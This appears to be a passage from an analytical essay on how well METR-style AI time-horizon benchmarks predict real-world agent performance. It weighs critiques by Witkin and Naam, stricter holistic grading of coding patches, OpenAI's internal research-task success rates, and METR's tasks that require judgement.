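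The 30% figure describes models from early 2025 or before. Messier tasks also tend to be longer, so messiness explains only part of the low success rate. But messiness also lowered success among tasks of equal length, so a time horizon measured on mostly clean tasks will overstate the length of messy tasks that models can complete, even if METR timed every task perfectly.

Witkin's other main criticism concerns the timing. He argues that most of METR's baseliners gained by working slowly, because METR paid them $50–100 an hour. But METR also paid bonuses, and the fastest person to succeed on a task received the full hourly rate multiplied by everyone's average time. At $75 an hour and an average of four hours, an extra hour of work earns $75, while the bonus for being fastest is $300. Slowing down by an hour therefore raises expected pay only if it lowers the chance of being fastest by less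 than 25 percentage points. With three or four people on each task, the drop could be larger or smaller than that.

His evidence on overheads is firmer. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. This makes short tasks look longer than they are, which would hide some of the growth in horizons. If every recorded time includes 5 minutes of overhead, a 10-minute task contains 5 minutes of work and a 100-minute task contains 95. The second task then involves 19 times as much work as the first, though its recorded time is only 10 times as long.

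Witkin expects a larger error in the opposite direction, because specialists would save the most time on long tasks. If specialists could do a 10-minute task in 5 minutes and a 10-hour task in one hour, the gap between the two tasks would shrink from 5.9 doublings to 3.6, and a doubling time of four months would become about six and a half. That correction would be substantial, but horizons would still grow exponentially. A reader commenting on the article similarly replied that the steady pattern matters more than the exact minutes.

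Witkin also suspects that models have seen many of the answers. Of the 35 HCAST task families he could trace in the original suite, 11 consist of tasks with public solutions, and the tasks in another 10 are public. When METR later left out the public tasks of version 1.1, most models' horizons changed little. This only partly addresses his concern, because METR counted a much smaller share of the tasks as public than he did.

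Witkin concludes that the graph "cannot be saved". Another reader replied that the graph clearly contains some information, and that critics should write down which kinds of work they do and don't expect it to predict.

### Work that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

One way to test the benchmarks is to grade the same work twice, first with automated tests and then by having a person review it as a whole, as a colleague would. METR calls the second method holistic scoring and found that agents' performance "drops substantially" under it.

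The hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified check only what a patch does, but a reviewer also has to decide whether the project should keep it. A patch can pass the tests and still lack documentation, ignore the project's conventions or repeat existing code, so a score can overstate how often a model's patches are ready to use. Scores can also understate how often a model fixes the fault, because some tests reject correct repairs, as OpenAI's audits found.

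METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists a study of how success on SWE-bench Verified translates into real-world effectiveness. Project maintainers are the natural judges for such a study because they decide which patches to merge. Counting only the patches they would accept could change how two models rank, as well as their scores. If one model passes the tests on 80% of tasks and maintainers would merge 55% of those patches, it produces a usable repair on 44% of tasks. A second model that passes the tests on 70% of tasks, with 65% of those patches good enough to merge, does so on 45.5%. Maintainers also reject some human patches, so a fair study would have them judge human patches too, without telling them which are which.

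Stricter review can eliminate an agent's 80% time horizon and shorten its 50% horizon. Suppose reviewers reject a quarter of the work that passes its tests, whatever the length of the task. Even an agent that passed every test would then succeed only 75% of the time, so no agent would have an 80% horizon. An agent's 50% horizon would move to the task length where it passes two-thirds of the tests instead of half. With a slope of 0.55 log-odds per doubling of task length, that shortens the horizon by almost 60%.

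### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) reports how often coding agents complete research tasks from OpenAI's staff without human intervention. Both the success rates and the human times are estimates.

OpenAI's first figures, from September, used a looser standard. According to The Rundown AI, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in, and the charts left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. For example, if 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the chart shows a 50% success rate, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

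The November figures allow a rough estimate of the slope and the horizons. The two bands of task length have geometric midpoints of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, exactly one doubling apart, so the slope is the difference between their log-odds. In October the log-odds were −0.16 and −0.62. The last three rows of the table are estimates from these two points, not figures OpenAI published.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
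|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Slope, log-odds per doubling | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October slope is close to the slope of about 0.55 that strong models show on METR's suite, and far steeper than the 0.08 that Mertens and colleagues found when workers rated short written answers. So task length seems to predict failure on real research tasks much as it does on METR's suite.

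OpenAI's October horizon of 2.2 hours is about a fifth of METR's cautious June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was 11.3 hours. It is almost what METR first measured for GPT-5, a model released more than a year earlier. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on work assigned by employees than on METR's original suite, whose tasks are easier and simpler to verify.

Some or all of the fivefold gap could come from the human completion times. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers on the same repairs. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who already knows the code, a task estimated at 2.2 hours might take one of METR's contractors between 11 and 40 hours. On that assumption, the two 50% horizons don't conflict.

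A curve fitted to only two points is imprecise, and the 80% horizon is especially uncertain because it lies three doublings below the middle of the shorter band. If the October rates were 49% and 32% instead of 46% and 35%, the 80% horizon would be 42 minutes. If they were 43% and 38%, it would be 39 seconds. The 50% horizon would range only from 1.1 to 2.7 hours.

Success also varies greatly with the kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing software to run models for users. At the October slope, that gap is as large as the effect of making a task nearly 40 times longer.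 Task length may explain some of the gap, since checking on a training run is probably quicker than writing such software.

Even the direction of the trend should be read with care, because researchers choose what to delegate, whereas benchmark tasks stay the same from one model to the next. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), relays OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed the tasks they assign as the models improved. Agents' working time grew from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days for each day a researcher worked, so the mix of tasks very likely did change. The figures understate progress if researchers began to delegate harder work, and overstate it if they learned which tasks suit an agent.

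### Naam's comparison at 80% success

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares company data with benchmark horizons at 80% success. He estimates a real horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons he derives from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine hours and six hours.

METR did not measure those longer horizons. Naam derives them from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, assuming that the horizon doubles with every five points. The highest value on the METR chart he reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times his figure for OpenAI and 27 times his figure for Google. Using that measured value instead of the derived horizons cuts the ratio for OpenAI by more than half and the ratio for Google by about a third, but it compares an Anthropic model with other companies' models. Naam also criticizes forecasts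 that go much further. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the most powerful models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam estimates that the original AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of very rapid progress, overestimates real task lengths by more than 100 times.

Naam grants that METR and the AI 2027 forecasters both expected a gap, because people who know a field work faster than METR's baseliners. He argues that this accounts for a factor of ten at most. Dividing 33 by ten leaves a factor of 3.3, or about seven months of progress at one doubling every four months. Using the full range of 5 to 18 that METR saw in its own code leaves a factor of 1.8 to 6.6, so a real gap probably remains, though it is much smaller than 33-fold.

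The choice of 80% widens the gap further. Benchmark designers try to remove impossible tasks, but real assignments include some that nobody could complete as written, and these limit success at every length. If a tenth of the tasks are impossible and the slope is 0.46, the 50% horizon falls by 29% but the 80% horizon falls by 65%. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools. His result depends on the size of that adjustment, although he reports that other plausible values don't change his conclusions much.

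His second claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. The two-point estimates also show slow growth over a longer period, with a rise of only about 30% from March to October. OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By the five-point rule, that rate would have nearly quadrupled the 80% horizon in the same seven months, so on this evidence the rule greatly overestimates the horizon's growth for work inside OpenAI.

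At 50%, however, the estimated horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling every five months. The underlying success rates improved at least as fast as the benchmark trend. Between March and October, log-odds of success rose at a yearly rate of about 1.8 on tasks of two to four hours and 2.2 on tasks of four to eight hours. A horizon that doubles every four months implies a gain of about 1.65 a year, given a slope of 0.55 log-odds per doubling of task length. OpenAI's agents therefore seem to have improved quickly on long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones, and an 80% horizon mainly reflects that unreliability. The 80% horizon is more relevant to an employer who wants to stop checking the work, but the gains on long tasks probably matter more for forecasting when agents will first manage week-long projects.

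Naam regards the benchmark figures as "narrowly correct" for the tasks that METR uses and objects mostly to applying them to other tasks. The claim about real work in general rests on data from two companies, and he notes that Anthropic has released much less detail than OpenAI.

### Tasks that require judgement

Every number so far depends on someone being able to tell whether a task succeeded. Developers train models heavily on coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and that training may help the models less with work that is hard to check. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, therefore included tasks in which the difficult part is deciding what is good.

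In one of these, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers, who design such evaluations themselves, scored the results. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Neither task has a hidden test for the agent to pass, and more trial and error helps only if the agent can recognise an improvement.

Reports of the first result seem to conflict. Newsroom America, summarising coverage by *MIT Technology Review*, states that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. The article doesn't define the bar, but the two statements can both be true if a design can clear it without being useful to METR. The safest reading is that the designs have improved a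 good deal in a year but METR has yet to receive one it would use.

In OpenAI's internal data, the company's agents succeeded on only 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and evaluating models, compared with 72% of technical questions. Building such an environment takes a lot of ordinary programming as well as judgement, so poor judgement may not be the cause of the lower success rate.

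Researchers at OpenAI still think they are better than the agents at choosing promising directions and at assessing code, data and scientific writing. According to TechRadar, assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. An agent that can't recognise its own poor work will submit it as finished, and an automatic grader may well accept it.

Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Human graders are slow and disagree with each other, and their standards can drift between one year's models and the next. If the same people regraded older models' work alongside the new, without knowing which was which, evaluators could at least distinguish real improvement from a change in grading standards.
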